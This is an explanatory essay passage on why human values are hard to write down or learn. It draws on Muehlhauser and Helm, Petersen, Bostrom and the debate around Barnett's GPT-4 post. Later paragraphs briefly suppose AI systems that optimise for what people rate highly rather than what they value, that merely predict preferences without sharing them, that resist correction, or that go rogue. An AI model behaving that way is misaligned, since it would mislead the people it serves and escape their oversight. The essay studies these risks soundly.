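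They have a separate reason to distrust values that people write down themselves. In an experiment they describe, men pointed to the more attractive of two photographed faces and then explained their choice while looking at the photograph again. Sometimes the researchers had secretly swapped the photographs. Very few of the men noticed, and the rest readily gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. One said he liked the woman's smile, although he had picked a woman who looked solemn. Someone who tries to write down her values by explaining her choices could make similar mistakes. This doesn't show that her values are complex, since people can also be wrong about simple facts.

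Muehlhauser and Helm recommend extrapolating what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wish to have. Like Dai, they think this might make values simpler. They ask whether someone who could choose her own preferences would still demand regular doses of ice cream. But Dai saw possible simplicity as a reason to consider writing values down, whereas Muehlhauser and Helm see it as an advantage of having a machine extrapolate them.

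They acknowledge that extrapolation also requires choices, such as which method to use and whose values to include. The calculation about getting everything right applies to these choices too. If there are only three, a 90% chance of getting each one right gives a 73% chance of getting them all right, which is better than 31%, but nobody knows how many there are.

The choice of whose values to include would matter less if people came to agree after reflection. Muehlhauser and Helm hope for some convergence, for instance between followers of different religions who learn that neither god exists. Forethought is more doubtful, arguing that people agree as much as they do partly because they have hardly begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be close together, but if they walk 100 miles, a small difference in direction can leave them far apart.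 Advanced AI could let each person explore the results of millions of years of reflection, which would remove many factual errors but might also make people's values differ much more.

### What a learner needs to start with

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, agrees that human values are too complex to program directly, and thinks our best hope is a machine that learns them. But he raises a puzzle about how a machine could learn to value something for its own sake. To learn, it has to compare its results with some standard. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen because keeping the queen usually helps it win, but it will sacrifice the queen if that wins the game. It didn't learn to value winning, because winning was the standard it started with. Similarly, if a machine adjusts its values to meet a standard, its real goal seems to be meeting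 that standard.

One solution, from Bostrom, is to give the machine a fixed goal that it doesn't fully understand, such as realising the values described in a letter inside a sealed envelope. The machine can change its beliefs about what those values are without changing its goal, and it has a reason to avoid drastic actions that might conflict with them. Somebody still has to write the goal by hand, but referring to the letter takes far fewer words than writing out the values it describes.

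Until the machine is sure what the letter says, it can give each possible theory a weight according to how likely it is. Suppose it gives equal weight to the total and average views, and has to choose between the three small worlds from earlier. We can put both views on a common scale by giving their best world a 1 and their worst a 0:

| World | Total view | Average view | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
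| A: 100 people at 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| B: 1,000 people at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C: 100 people at 14, 50 at −2 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

The machine chooses C, which neither view ranks best or worst. But this result depends on the scale from 0 to 1, which someone also had to choose. If the machine used the raw scores instead, the total view's scores in the thousands would outweigh the average view's, which are never above 10, and it would choose B.

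Petersen also worries that a machine that learns its goal by observing the world may come to believe that its goal is whichever one is easiest to achieve. A person who can't reach some grapes may similarly decide that she never wanted them. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. He proposes blending simpler goals into a complex one that a machine can learn.

### What language models changed

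Learning from examples used to look unreliable. Muehlhauser and Helm repeat a story about an army that trained a program to spot tanks in photographs of a forest. The photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, so the program learned to recognise shadows instead of tanks. But language models now learn from enormous amounts of human text and then from people's feedback on their answers, and they make detailed moral judgements that no programmer wrote down.

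Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 should have made some well-known pessimists, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, more hopeful. They had thought it would be hard to produce a function that rates how good any outcome is. According to a 2017 Arbital page that Barnett quotes, a rule for learning human values might be much shorter than the values themselves, but every formal proposal for such a rule had quickly failed. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was close to judging outcomes about as well as an ordinary person could, since anyone can describe an outcome to it and usually get a reasonable opinion. In his view, the complexity of value shows that machines need to learn our values, but is little evidence of how hard that is.

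Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about doing good, or that the pessimists expected intelligent machines to misunderstand people. In the discussion of his post, Yudkowsky nevertheless emphasised that he had always expected a superintelligent machine to predict human judgements easily. He thinks the hard part is getting a machine to *prefer* what people value. The complexity of those values makes this harder, because the machine's preferences have to contain more than a single bit of information. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help if someone could build the machine but don't solve the main problem.

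A commenter summarised Barnett's side as the claim that a very short program can now point to human values, by calling GPT and asking it what is good. Another objected that an equally short program could dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers. Others replied that a stranger would be too slow and ignorant to guide a superintelligent machine, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and share its knowledge. That is a good reason to think the model is more useful than the stranger, but the objector is right that the program's shortness means little, because almost all of the information is in the model.

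The model doesn't make human values simpler than pleasure either. A program that uses it to rate how much pleasure an outcome contains would be about as short as one that uses it to rate how good the outcome is. One participant argued that human values must be much simpler than GPT-4 as a whole, since GPT-4 also encodes so much else, but this gives only a very loose upper limit on their complexity. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes 1.6 trillion bits to store, which is 400,000 times the invented figure of four million bits for human values.

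Training could also select the wrong goal. Another commenter argued that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, so we should ask whether the right goal becomes easier to specify than the wrong ones. Suppose that, given a particular model of the world, it takes 40 bits to specify what people value and 30 to specify what people rate highly. If both goals fit the training data and training favours simpler goals by a factor of two per bit, training is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times more likely to select what people rate highly. A better model of the world might reduce these to 30 and 20 bits, but the odds would stay the same.

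A defender of current models asked what evidence shows that they merely predict human preferences and don't share them. Good answers can't settle this, since a model could give them in either case. Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, thought that current models do care about our preferences, but doubted that powerful ones would do so robustly. He thought this would require them to care about nothing that conflicts with those preferences, extend them correctly to new situations, and keep doing both while optimising much harder. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could make a model that users couldn't trick into breaking its rules, even without extra filters on its inputs or outputs.

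The success of language models is strong evidence that learning values from people works better than writing them out by hand, at least for ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence for questions about copied minds or galaxies full of bliss, because people disagree about these and a model has no settled view to learn. Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than an ordinary person's. That seems fair for an assistant that answers questions, but less so for a maximiser, which would search for the strange cases where ordinary judgement is least reliable.

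Machines might not need a complete set of values to be safe. One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post would rather give them aims such as corrigibility, the willingness to let people correct them, but thought that human text doesn't teach this because humans don't value it. Another replied that people do write about corrigibility, so models can learn what it means. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that what matters most is whether a machine rejects opportunities to go rogue, not whether it wants the same long-term future as we do. A machine could reject them without knowing whether total or average well-being is better, but it would still have to recognise them, including ones unlike anything in its training.
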